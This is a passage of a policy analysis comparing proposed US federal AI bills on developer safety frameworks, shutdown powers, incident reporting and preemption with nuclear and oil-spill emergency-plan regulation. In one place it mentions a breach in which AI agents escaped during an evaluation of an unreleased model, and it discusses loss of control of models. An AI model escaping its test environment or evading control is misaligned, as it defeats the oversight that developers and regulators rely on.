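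The bill doesn't generally require developers to file the framework, but a developer that redacts a document before publishing it must send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy, so federal officials would often see incident-response details that California's officials don't. However, a developer could avoid this by keeping its detection methods and shutdown steps in a separate internal playbook. The framework would then need no redactions, and the developer wouldn't have to send a copy, unless the minimum requirements specified how much detail the framework must include.

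ARI's blueprint would have developers file every framework with the regulator, which would publish them all in a catalogue. Each framework would name an officer responsible for it, state when the developer notifies federal authorities, and set the conditions for stopping development or deployment, which are the part most like an incident-response plan. ARI promises confidentiality for separate filings on how far AI systems have taken over the developer's research, but doesn't explain how the catalogue would handle details that could help an intruder. Without protection for such details, developers would have a good reason to keep their frameworks general.

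The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) concerns what a company can do in an emergency, regardless of what it has promised in its documents. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from running, cut off all users, suspend a single account and shut the system down completely. The Department of Homeland Security would also have to consider requiring more gradual steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving services that depend on it to an earlier version. Hospitals or power companies that rely on the model might badly need that last option.

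Officials would verify a shutdown only after ordering one. The bill doesn't require drills, so a company could comply with a shutdown switch that its night staff have never used. The department might obtain the incident-response plan through its power to subpoena documents, but probably only once it was investigating.

### Changing the plan

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer change its framework immediately. If the change was a material modification, the developer would have 30 days to publish a justification. It would not have to notify the Under Secretary, and the bill gives no official the power to block the change. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for pausing a suspicious run and Anthropic's removal of its pledge to pause could both have taken effect at once under the bill.

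The bill improves on the state laws by having a regulator decide what "material" means. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to set criteria. These criteria could count a series of small edits together, as Kentucky does for insurance prices, or treat any change to shutdown authority as material. The bill's definition also covers a significant change in how a developer manages catastrophic risk under the framework, even if the developer hasn't edited the text. On that reading, OpenAI might have had to explain the new working rules it adopted in August 2026 before it revised its framework.

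A developer could still change its framework with a weak justification. The bill bans knowingly false statements only in the transparency reports that developers publish with new models, not in the framework or the reasons for changing it. California, by contrast, prohibits false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. General laws against deceiving the public might cover the statements that the bill leaves out.

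ARI's blueprint restricts the content of changes. The regulator would periodically update minimum standards but could never lower them. A developer could rewrite its framework as long as it still met the current minimum. ARI argues this would end a system in which developers "can revise their own safety commitments at will".

That is true only of commitments the minimum includes. Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge if it had gone further than the federal standard. But a standard requiring every American developer to pause in the same circumstances would have addressed much of the company's objection to pausing alone.

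The regulator would also draw on developers' published commitments when it set the next minimum, so a voluntary promise could become a permanent duty for the whole industry. A developer that is ahead on safety might welcome this because its competitors would have to catch up, but a developer that is unsure whether it can keep a promise would do better not to make it.

A minimum that can't be lowered could also preserve a bad rule. For example, it might have kept in force the three-month evaluation deadline that Anthropic blamed for rushed tests. ARI would allow a technical requirement to be loosened if advances in safety research meant the public was no worse protected. Somebody would first have to show that the public was no worse protected, and the old deadline would presumably apply until then.

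The strictest part of ARI's blueprint, in its discussion of emergency powers, is that development or deployment should stop while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. A developer would not need approval to change a safeguard, but an examiner's objection could have much the same effect as a refusal. The blueprint sets no deadline for resolving such disputes, which would matter a great deal to a company with a model ready for release.

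### Private assessors or government examiners

Under the FRONTIER Act, no official would decide whether a developer's plan is good enough. Every large developer would hire an auditor each year, as in Illinois, to check whether it had substantially complied with its framework. Only very large developers would also need an independent verification organisation (IVO) to review whether their plans were adequate.

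The Under Secretary would license IVOs after examining their methods, staff and independence from the AI industry. The developer would choose a licensed IVO and give it access to unredacted documents, staff and systems. At least every six months, the IVO would report any weaknesses and recommend corrections to the developer and the Under Secretary. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have another seven days to assess whether that response was adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would send the Under Secretary a copy of the framework in force during the period.

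If new information convinced an IVO between its six-monthly reports that an earlier favourable finding no longer held, it would have seven days to report that. But the bill doesn't require a developer to tell its IVO about a change to the framework, so the IVO might first learn of one from the public justification up to 30 days later.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO model, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes faster than any law. It thinks competing assessors can keep improving their methods while the government stays in control by being able to revoke their licences. This is a serious answer to the problem of officials who can't tell a good containment procedure from a bad one, because the government would need only enough expertise to judge a few assessors. The assessors could hire specialists for each type of risk.

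ARI disagrees about who should judge adequacy. It accepts that private bodies could eventually check compliance, since the government may not have enough examiners to inspect every developer continuously. But it would never delegate decisions about adequacy, which it regards as a question of public policy because the answer shapes the next set of standards. It also notes that no healthy market of IVOs exists yet, so federal examiners would do all the work at first. A standing team of examiners would supervise each company, as the Federal Reserve does with the largest banks.

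The lack of a market is also a practical problem for the FRONTIER Act. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with capacity for the work. If nobody qualified, adequacy reviews would never start. Even if licensing started quickly, the deadline would probably fall at least 18 months after the bill became law.

An IVO would also face opposing pressures to report weaknesses and to please its clients. It would lose its licence if a model it verified turned out to have inadequate protection, unless it had identified the failure and recommended adequate corrections, so it would have a reason to report every weakness it could think of. But few companies have spent $10 billion on AI in three years, so an IVO that annoyed one client could lose much of its income. ARI would reduce the pressure to please clients by paying assessors through a fund that the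 regulator administers and by limiting how much of an IVO's revenue could come from one developer.

The bill would protect licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they assessed. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Immunity might persuade firms to enter a new and risky business. ARI would allow limited protection while government examiners do the same checks, but not once the public depends mainly on the IVO's work. ARI's rule seems better, because nobody else would judge adequacy under the FRONTIER Act, so the public would depend on the IVO from the first day.

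The IVOs' standard is also a strange fit for incident response. They would assess whether a developer's safeguards are good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh the catastrophic risk. Read literally, this standard could allow a very useful model to pass with a poor containment plan. The minimum requirements might prevent this if they turn out to be binding and specific enough.

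### From a bad assessment to an emergency order

Under the July text, an IVO's finding that a plan was inadequate had few direct consequences. The developer would have to describe its response, but the text didn't clearly require it to make the recommended corrections. The Under Secretary could order another assessment, and future regulations might require corrective action. The next clear power was an emergency order to suspend or restrict the model, which would be a drastic response to a flaw such as a vague paragraph about who may shut the model down.

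Fathom, which otherwise praised the bill, asked for tools that the government could use before a catastrophe was imminent. Trahan later proposed such a tool in an outline of a revised bill, published on 19 November. The revised bill would let federal officials order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). It would also expand independent verification and create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department.

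This would be a considerable change because an official could leave a developer's plan in force and still require a better shutdown procedure within a few weeks, which is roughly how file-and-use works in insurance. The official would have the authority to require the change but would rely on the IVO for technical judgement. The effect would depend largely on how the bill defined "inadequate" and whether a developer could keep using the old safeguards while it appealed, but Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

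The Secretary of Commerce would hold the emergency power and could restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem. If there was no time for that, the order could take effect immediately. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days, after which the Secretary would need a new finding to renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to 10 years.

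The Secretary could tie an order to particular safeguards and so reverse a dangerous change to a plan, at least indirectly. For example, the order could bar internal use of a model until the developer restored its old monitoring. The threshold for an order may also be lower than it sounds, because the bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material. A Secretary could argue that the risk only has to exist now, even if the catastrophe is unlikely to happen soon. A developer would object that this reading makes "imminent" meaningless.

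These orders would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI claims that the Trump administration is already "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria", though its blueprint gives no examples. If the claim is right, some American developers already need informal permission in effect, without published standards, deadlines or a clear way to appeal. The FRONTIER Act would instead require the government to give reasons and let a developer challenge them.

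ARI's proposal would involve a judge much sooner than the FRONTIER Act. Emergency orders would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer could get a hearing at the Commerce Department within weeks, but could challenge a provisional order in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order was issued. Seventy-two hours may be too short for the government to understand a complicated incident, but 45 days is a long time for a company to stop using its main product without a judge's review.

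The AI Kill Switch Act would give the power to Homeland Security, but only after an incident. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department didn't answer within five days, the request would automatically fail, whereas under deemed approval a request is granted if the regulator doesn't answer in time.

Lieu's bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that a covered incident must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began during an evaluation of an unreleased model. The government could argue that the test was no longer structured once the agents had escaped, but the bill should settle this explicitly. The timing may explain the gap, because although Lieu introduced the bill two days after OpenAI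 disclosed its role, the text is dated 13 July, before either company had disclosed anything.

Even where the bill applied, developers would have 15 days to report an incident. The FRONTIER Act would require them to report within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. Unlike California's law, it would also count the theft of model weights or loss of control of a model as an incident even if nobody was hurt.

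### One national rule or a federal floor

The most heated argument over the FRONTIER Act has been about preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state law. The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. In its summary, Trahan's office names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt existing laws.

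The clause would also appear to bar states from requiring approval before a developer trains or releases a model, because the area of outside auditing includes such approval. The federal government would then have no approval rule of its own and would prevent California from trying one. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

Technology companies argue that they can't build one product under dozens of different laws, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, has made this case for several years. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. CCIA's economist estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including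 about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the group's own assumptions.

Most of that argument has little to do with safety plans. Only three states have laws on frontier frameworks, and these laws share much of their wording. OpenAI and Anthropic helped shape the laws in New York and Illinois. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, has described aligned state laws as "reverse federalism", a route to a national standard before Congress acts. If the states keep copying one another, developers will have much of the uniformity they want.

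Industry has a better argument about incident reporting. Once all three state laws are fully in force, a company whose stolen model led to injuries would have to report to California within 15 days and to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. The staff writing those reports may also be trying to contain the theft. A single federal report that the government passed on to the states would be an improvement. The FRONTIER Act would allow this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive the federal reports.

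Opponents of preemption object on different grounds. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) has fought the administration's attempts to use a December 2025 executive order and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement to override state AI laws without Congress. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports EPIC's argument that neither the president nor an agency has that authority. Congress does have it, so this objection would not apply to the FRONTIER Act. Others oppose the policy itself. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws.

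Trahan's November outline would replace the July clause with a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Under a similar proposal from ARI, meeting a federal duty would satisfy a state duty that covers the same conduct and is no more protective. Lieu also wants a floor and is drafting a separate bill on testing, auditing and disclosure.

A federal floor would be hard to apply to rules on changing a plan. If California required its emergency office to approve every change, while federal law let changes take effect at once, the state rule would better protect people from a developer that weakened its plan. But it would protect them less when a developer had to wait for approval to change a plan it knew was failing. A court would have to weigh these dangers to decide whether the state law was "more protective". California could much more easily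 defend a rule that required approval only for changes that weaken a plan.

The July text also sets no delayed start date for preemption, so state duties could lapse the day the bill became law, while developers would have up to a year to publish their federal frameworks. A floor would presumably avoid that gap if it displaced a state law only once a federal duty was in force.

### Prospects in the new Congress

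Neither House bill appears to have reached a vote. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a full House vote on a combined package in December. Instead, Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections, and Trahan began rewriting the bill. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, relay a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would also require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement.

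Bills that haven't passed expire when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. In January he becomes the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, which should help him if he has to reintroduce it. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), says that some bipartisan interest could produce legislation but that divided government makes its scope and timing uncertain. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, short of the 60 votes most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto whatever passes.

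The most demanding proposal is the National AI Charter Act from Pramila Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington state. It would require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years, and Congress itself would have to approve charters for companies worth at least $1 billion. Companies could not release a high-risk system until it had been tested at an isolated government site, and inspectors could order a shutdown in an emergency, according to Broadband Breakfast. The government would therefore approve companies in advance and check their models, but a ten-year charter would be a poor way to review an incident-response plan that changes every few months, unless the inspectors also examined the plan between renewals.

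Until Congress acts, the main national arrangement is the White House accord, which consists largely of voluntary steps such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump describes his approach as "self-policing". An advantage of the accord is that auditors could start work long before any bill took effect. But a company that disliked an auditor's findings about its incident-response plan could ignore them without breaking the law. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

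## Nuclear power: changes allowed unless they weaken the plan

In the US, a company can change its reactor's emergency plan without prior approval unless the change would make the plan less effective. This rule is in federal regulation 10 CFR 50.54(q), and the American AI laws have no equivalent. Britain is stricter and requires the regulator to agree before a company makes any change to an approved emergency plan.

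### How emergency plans came to need approval

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Two days later, officials were still unsure how much radiation might escape, and the governor advised pregnant women and young children within five miles of the plant to leave. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, began reconsidering the role of emergency planning that June and adopted new rules in August 1980.

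Since then, the NRC has needed "reasonable assurance" that adequate protective measures can and will be taken in a radiological emergency before it licenses a reactor to operate. Under the 1980 rule, the NRC judges the plant's own plan and relies on the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess the state and local plans for protecting people nearby. In a licensing hearing, FEMA's finding stands unless someone rebuts it, but the NRC makes the final decision. The rule also made licence holders send the NRC their detailed procedures for carrying out the plan.

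Both agencies judge plans against the same 16 planning standards (Federal Register, 2019). The standards cover subjects such as who is in charge, how staff classify an emergency, how they warn the authorities, and how they train. The wording is broad because it has to fit both a power company and a county government. NRC and FEMA's *Criteria for Preparation and Evaluation of Radiological Emergency Response Plans and Preparedness* (2019) breaks the standards into specific criteria that an evaluator can check.

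### The test for a change

Before changing its plan, a licensee must analyse whether the new version would still meet the regulations and whether it would be less effective than the current one.

| Effect of the change | What the licensee does |
|---|---|
| The plan would no longer meet a regulation | Asks the NRC for an exemption from that regulation |
| The plan would meet the regulations but be less effective | Applies for a licence amendment and waits |
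| The plan would meet the regulations and be no less effective | Makes the change and reports it within 30 days |

When a licensee makes a change without approval, it keeps a record of the change for three years and sends the NRC a report that includes a summary of the analysis. A licence amendment is much more formal. The licensee has to describe the change in full, and affected members of the public can ask for a hearing.

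The NRC (2011) revised the rule to define a "reduction in effectiveness" as a change that reduces the licensee's "capability to perform an emergency planning function" in a radiological emergency. A planning function is something the licensee must be able to do, such as notifying state officials or estimating how much radiation has escaped. Cutting pages from a plan therefore doesn't count as a reduction if staff could still perform these functions as well as before.

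The NRC explains how to apply the test in Regulatory Guide 1.219. The draft of the latest revision, the NRC's *Guidance on Making Changes to Emergency Plans for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2015), works through examples on both sides of the line, without naming the plants. (The NRC issued the revision in July 2016.)

In one example, the approved plan describes a fire department inside the plant's protected area, with qualified firefighters on duty around the clock. The licensee wants to replace it with a brigade of shift workers who also have other jobs, backed up by a fire department farther away. The licensee finds that staff would then take longer to start fighting a fire. That is a reduction in effectiveness, so the licensee has to apply for an amendment and keep the old fire department in the meantime. The NRC might still approve the change if it concluded that the slower response was adequate,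 because the test only determines whether the licensee can make the change without approval.

In the other example, an emergency plan lists two positions on each shift that support the fire brigade, and the licensee wants to remove them. A separate fire-protection rule has already allowed it to shrink the brigade, but the licensee must still check whether removing the positions would weaken the emergency plan. It analyses its shift staffing again and finds that the remaining workers could still perform every function the plan gives them, so it can remove the positions immediately and tell the NRC afterwards.

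The test is stricter than it first appears. It makes no exception for "minor" reductions, so the licensee has to decide whether a change weakens the plan at all. The licensee can't argue that the accident is very unlikely, because the NRC treats emergency planning as a precaution regardless of the odds. It should also treat anything that could delay a response as a possible reduction, including a change to when a time limit starts. Licensees have 15 minutes after declaring an emergency to notify the authorities and recommend how to protect the public, so a small delay can matter.

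A change that looks more cautious can also weaken a plan. Suppose a licensee changes its plan to recommend evacuating everyone within five miles, whatever the wind direction. People upwind would face the dangers of evacuation without avoiding any radiation.

The hardest cases involve companies that promised more than the regulations required. A company with more staff on each shift than the guidance calls for may want to cut back to the recommended number. According to the NRC, whether the cut needs approval depends on why the extra staff were there. If the company was being cautious, it may be able to show that the cut doesn't weaken the plan. But if the extra staff made up for the long time reinforcements take to reach a remote plant, the cut probably needs approval.

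### When licensees misjudge the test

In 2013, companies permanently closed four reactors at three sites: Crystal River in Florida, Kewaunee in Wisconsin and San Onofre in California. The NRC found that the change process had been misapplied at all three sites, and revised its guide largely for this reason. Some licensees had assumed that closing a reactor, and updating its safety analysis under a different rule, also changed the baseline for judging changes to the emergency plan. They compared their new plans with what they thought a closed plant needed, when they should have compared them with the plans the NRC had approved.

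That mistake could make a large cut look harmless. Some accidents possible at an operating reactor can't happen at a closed one, but spent fuel may stay in a pool on site for years, and a fire there could be severe. The licensee may well be right that it needs fewer emergency staff, but section 50.54(q) requires it to ask the NRC, which then decides which risks remain.

Licensees also have an incentive to conclude that a change doesn't weaken the plan, because one that does needs a licence amendment, which takes time. A final rule of November 2026 puts most contested licence amendments on a track that usually has a 12-month schedule, according to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*. Other delays have become shorter, because amendments on emergency planning have been able to skip an environmental assessment since April 2026, according to the National Law Review's *NRC Amends and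 Expands NEPA Categorical Exclusions for Routine Licensing Actions*.

The NRC has some protection against wrong answers. Its staff screen licensees' reports and review a sample of the changes that could reduce effectiveness. This review doesn't count as approval, so an inspector can still object later. If the agency finds that a plant's preparedness no longer gives reasonable assurance, the licensee has four months to fix the problem before the NRC decides whether to shut the plant down or take other action. Before making certain changes, such as eliminating a key emergency position, licensees can arrange a call with NRC staff, who can explain the rule but can't say whether the change would reduce effectiveness. A licensee that wants a firm answer has to apply for an amendment.

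The rough test given earlier, which weighed the harm that reviewers would prevent (*p* × *q* × *H*) against the cost of delaying sound changes, (1 − *p*) × *D*, shows why this arrangement can still be worthwhile. That version assumed that every change had to wait. Now suppose the company sorts the changes first. Let *r* be the share of weakening changes that it correctly sends for approval, and *f* the share of sound changes that it sends by mistake. Approval is then worth having when

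*p* × *r* × *q* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*.

If a company recognises 80% of its weakening changes and needlessly submits 5% of its sound ones, *f* divided by *r* is 1/16. The harm needed to justify an approval rule is then a sixteenth of what it would be if every change had to wait. But the other 20% of the weakening changes take effect without approval, and the regulator has to find them afterwards. These numbers are illustrative, since the NRC's guide doesn't include a rate of wrong answers. The closures in 2013 suggest, though, that *r* can drop sharply when companies face an unfamiliar situation, and that several can make the same mistake at once.

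### Departing from the licence in an emergency

In an emergency, operators may have to do something the plan doesn't allow within minutes, before they could change the plan. Section 50.54(x) lets a licensee take reasonable action that departs from a licence condition or a technical specification, one of the detailed operating limits in its licence. The exception applies only when the licensee must act immediately to protect public health and safety, and no action within the rules would obviously give adequate or equivalent protection.

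Under section 50.54(y), a licensed senior operator, a control-room supervisor whom the NRC has examined and licensed individually, has to approve the action before anyone takes it. At a permanently closed reactor, a certified fuel handler can approve it instead. NRC's *When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* cites the agency's 1983 explanation that any licensed senior operator for the reactor could make the decision, but that it would pass to more senior company staff if they were available. The company doesn't have to reach the NRC first, but if it departs from a technical specification, it has to notify the agency within an hour.

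The licensee must normally follow its emergency plan as a condition of its licence, so this power also covers emergencies in which the plan itself is the problem. A permanent change to the plan still has to pass the usual test once the emergency is over.

### Exercises

The NRC also requires evidence that people can carry out the plan. Every two years, each plant has to exercise its emergency plan, and state and local authorities have to exercise theirs. The licensee sends its scenario to the NRC at least 60 days before the exercise. Over an eight-year cycle, the scenarios have to include an attack on the plant, an emergency with little or no release of radiation, and one that becomes severe very quickly. This variety matters because staff who always rehearse the same accident could be unprepared for others.

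Each exercise ends with a formal critique, and the licensee has to correct any weaknesses identified in it. If an exercise doesn't show that the emergency staff have kept their key skills, the NRC can require another after consulting FEMA. FEMA evaluates the part of the exercise outside the plant.

An exercise can reveal a fault that nobody would notice by reading the plan. A licensee might promise in its plan that specialists will reach the emergency centre within an hour, but only a drill shows whether they answer their phones and can take over from the control room when they arrive. Similarly, the NRC considers an emergency centre activated only once staff are doing its work, or are ready and waiting for the control room to hand over, so the licensee should measure activation time up to that point.

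However, the NRC doesn't let licensees rely on performance scores alone to show that a change is harmless, because a licensee can score well without meeting the regulations. Under one of the industry's performance measures, for example, a licensee succeeds at notification once it has reached the first outside organisation, but the regulations require it to be able to reach all of them within 15 minutes.

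Companies can rely more heavily on exercises for some newer reactors. The NRC (2020) proposed alternative requirements under which a company demonstrates an effective response in drills and exercises. The final 2023 version covers small modular reactors, reactors that don't use ordinary water as a coolant, and non-power facilities, but not the large reactors that supply most US nuclear power.

### Britain's approval for every amendment

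Condition 11 of Britain's standard nuclear site licence requires licensees to have adequate arrangements for accidents and emergencies. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can specify which parts a licensee must submit for approval. Once ONR has approved those parts, Condition 11(3) prohibits any change to them that ONR hasn't also approved. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulated nuclear sites before ONR, described approval as a way to "freeze" a licensee's arrangements. A licensee that changes approved arrangements without ONR's approval commits an offence.

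Magnox, the company that ran the closed Chapelcross power station in Scotland, wanted it to have the same kind of emergency arrangements already used at other reactor sites it was decommissioning. To allow this, ONR had to withdraw the existing approval and issue a new one. Under the American rule, Magnox would first have assessed whether the new arrangements were less effective than the old ones.

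The British rule leaves less to the company's judgement. Every change to the approved text goes to ONR, so a licensee can't misclassify one. But this takes up a lot of the regulator's time. According to ONR's *Withdrawal of formal permissioning of Site Emergency Plans* (2025), an amendment typically involves one or more specialists, a site or project inspector and a more senior reviewer, and a director has to sign the approval. The full process applies even when the change matters little for safety.

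ONR's report recommends ending these approvals at 15 licensed sites, mostly closed reactors and waste facilities. An accident there would be unlikely to release much radiation beyond the site. Licensees would still need adequate arrangements, and ONR would visit about once a quarter, watch exercises and carry out inspections. ONR could also reimpose the approval requirement. The recommendation doesn't cover operating power stations.

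International Atomic Energy Agency safety standards complicate this slightly, because they call for the operator to submit its emergency plan to the regulator "for approval". ONR notes that the agency defines approval as any form of consent, and concludes that ONR's own visits, exercises and inspections will be enough. That seems a generous reading, since a company could change its plan before an inspector had consented to anything. But the practical argument for ONR's approach is strong, because paperwork for a closed reactor takes specialists' time away from more dangerous sites.

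The number of amendments is less clear. Judging by their reference numbers, the approvals in force at the 15 sites dated from 2016 to 2023, so some plans had gone years without an approved change. Perhaps little needed changing at a closed plant. ONR approved only the top-level plan, so licensees may also have made small improvements in the more detailed documents beneath it, or put them off because the approval process was so slow.

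### What the NRC proposes to change

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations. The NRC's resulting proposal on reactors, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (July 2026), would narrow the test in section 50.54(q).

Licensees would have to check whether a change made their plan less effective only if the change involved a "risk-significant" planning standard. The NRC puts classification, notification, assessment, protective actions, staffing and facilities in this group, which appears to cover six of the 16 standards. For the other ten, a licensee would only have to show that its plan still met the regulations.

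Replacing the on-site fire department would probably still need approval, because it concerns staffing. But the drill and exercise programme appears to be among the other ten standards. A licensee whose plan promised more drills than the regulations require could cut back to the minimum without approval, even if this made its staff slower. The NRC can reasonably argue that it should concentrate on the functions that protect the public most directly, but poor training can weaken all of those functions, and nobody may notice until the next exercise.

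The proposal would also stop requiring a review of the whole emergency programme by people with no direct responsibility for it. The NRC says this review is redundant because its own oversight has improved. The requirement would end at the same time as licensees began sending fewer changes for approval.

Other parts of the proposal would:

- let every type of reactor use the performance-based requirements that rely on drills and exercises;
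- remove the two-year window before licensing or fuel loading in which a company has to hold its first exercise, so that a delayed project doesn't have to repeat it;
- shrink the zone around a reactor where authorities prepare for immediate protective action, now about 10 miles in radius, to between 2 and 10 miles in general, and to the site boundary for reactors below 300 megawatts of thermal power.

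The public had until 31 August to comment, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026). The president's order gave the NRC 18 months to finish its new rules, a deadline that passed on 23 November 2026. In October the NRC finalised a different rule, on data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* called it the first major reactor rule completed under the order. The NRC doesn't appear to have finalised the July proposal, so the existing test still applies.

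The NRC has kept a version of that test in its newest regulations, Part 53, which it approved in March 2026 as an alternative way to license reactors. This version also depends on whether a change reduces the plan's effectiveness, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The July proposal would narrow this version too.

### Why the test works for reactors

A licensee can apply the test because it can compare a change against a plan that the NRC has approved and a list of functions that the plan must support. For each of the 16 standards, the NRC's guide gives examples of changes that typically need approval and changes that typically don't. Some of the functions also have time limits. A 15-minute limit leaves a company no room to argue that a slower procedure is just as good, as it could if the requirement were only to "respond promptly".

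The standards have also changed slowly. The NRC and FEMA published the previous edition of their joint criteria in November 1980 and didn't replace it until December 2019, a far longer period than any AI developer has had a safety framework. Most US reactors use the same basic technology as they did in 1980, and their main hazards are well understood. A licensee assessing whether three people can do the work of five during an accident can draw on decades of analyses, drills and inspections.

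The NRC has had to give more guidance on the test, or write alternative requirements, where the technology or its use has changed. The companies that closed reactors in 2013 applied the test wrongly, and the NRC had to explain what to compare. It has had to write the alternative requirements for newer reactor designs. It now proposes to decide with some applicants, case by case, which parts of the older rules their emergency plans should follow.

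## Oil spills: approved response plans and their record

In 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico, and a pipeline owned by the Canadian company Enbridge burst near Marshall, Michigan. Federal regulators had approved both companies' spill-response plans, and official investigators found serious faults in both plans. US rules on these plans are much stricter than any American AI law, because companies have to file the plan itself and regulators have to approve the plans for riskier operations.

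### What the Oil Pollution Act requires

In March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. The consortium that ran the nearby oil terminal got its equipment to the tanker hours later than it had promised in its response plan. Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year.

The act makes companies plan for a "worst case discharge", which for a facility or pipeline is the largest foreseeable spill in bad weather. A federal rule, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller, requires them to show how they would respond "to the maximum extent practicable". Offshore, that means within the limits of available technology and what responders can physically do. A plan can therefore comply even if the company expects to recover only part of the oil.

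Four agencies regulate oil spill response plans. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) covers onshore facilities such as storage depots, and the Coast Guard covers vessels and marine terminals. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE) covers offshore platforms and drilling, which its predecessor, the Minerals Management Service, regulated in 2010. The Pipeline and Hazardous Materials Safety Administration (PHMSA) covers onshore pipelines. Operators had to file plans from the start. According to a 2015 notice in the Federal Register, an offshore facility could not handle, store or transport oil after 18 February 1993 unless its operator had submitted a plan.

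The rules set detailed requirements for what a plan must contain. EPA's rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Facility response plans* (2021), requires a company to name a "qualified individual" with full authority to start removing oil, including the authority to sign contracts. The offshore and pipeline rules also require this person to be available 24 hours a day and able to commit the company's money. California's S.B. 53 does not require AI developers to name someone with similar authority to take a model offline.

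The company also has to secure the people and equipment it would need, usually by contract. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Oil-Spill Response Requirements for Facilities Located Seaward of the Coast Line* requires offshore operators to supply copies of these contracts or certify that they are in effect. Many operators rely on the same few contractors, so BSEE periodically checks whether each contractor has enough equipment for all the companies that cite it. A regulator reading one plan at a time could easily miss a shortage.

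### Approval and permission to operate

The act sets separate tests for filing and approval. For onshore facilities, a company must file a plan if a spill could cause "substantial harm" to the environment, but the plan needs approval only if the harm could be "significant and substantial". Congress intended this difference. According to a congressional report cited in vLex's *Pipeline safety*, a copy of PHMSA's 2005 rule, many companies were expected to file plans, and regulators were expected to review and approve only some of them.

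| Operator | Plans that need approval | Operating before approval | Important changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Onshore facilities (EPA) | Those with a risk of significant and substantial harm | New facilities must file before opening; EPA's rule sets no waiting period | Submit within 60 days |
| Vessels (Coast Guard) | All that the rules cover | Possible with temporary authorisation, for up to two years | Send amendments for information or approval |
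| Marine terminals (Coast Guard) | Those with a risk of significant and substantial harm | Possible with temporary authorisation | Submit within 30 days |
| Offshore facilities (BSEE) | All | Up to two years, if the operator certifies that it can respond | Submit within 15 days |
| Onshore pipelines (PHMSA) | Those with a risk of significant and substantial harm | Up to two years, with a similar certification | Change the plan immediately and submit within 30 days |

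The offshore rule requires BSEE to approve a response plan before the operator uses the facility, with an exception that lets the operator start work while BSEE reviews the plan. To use the exception, the operator must certify that it has the people and equipment to respond to a worst-case spill, and its contractors must confirm this. The Coast Guard has a similar arrangement for ships that aren't tankers, under *Interim operating authorization* in the Code of Federal Regulations, though the ship also needs the Coast Guard's written permission.

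This compromise lets the company operate for up to two years while it waits for a decision, provided it has some response capacity. If BSEE still hasn't approved the plan by then, the facility has to stop operating, whereas under deemed approval the agency's silence would count as approval. For an AI developer, though, two years would be longer than the useful life of most models.

A Coast Guard rule on FindLaw requires tanker owners to submit a response plan at least 60 days before carrying oil in US waters. Approval lasts up to five years, and an owner whose plan is rejected has 21 days to appeal.

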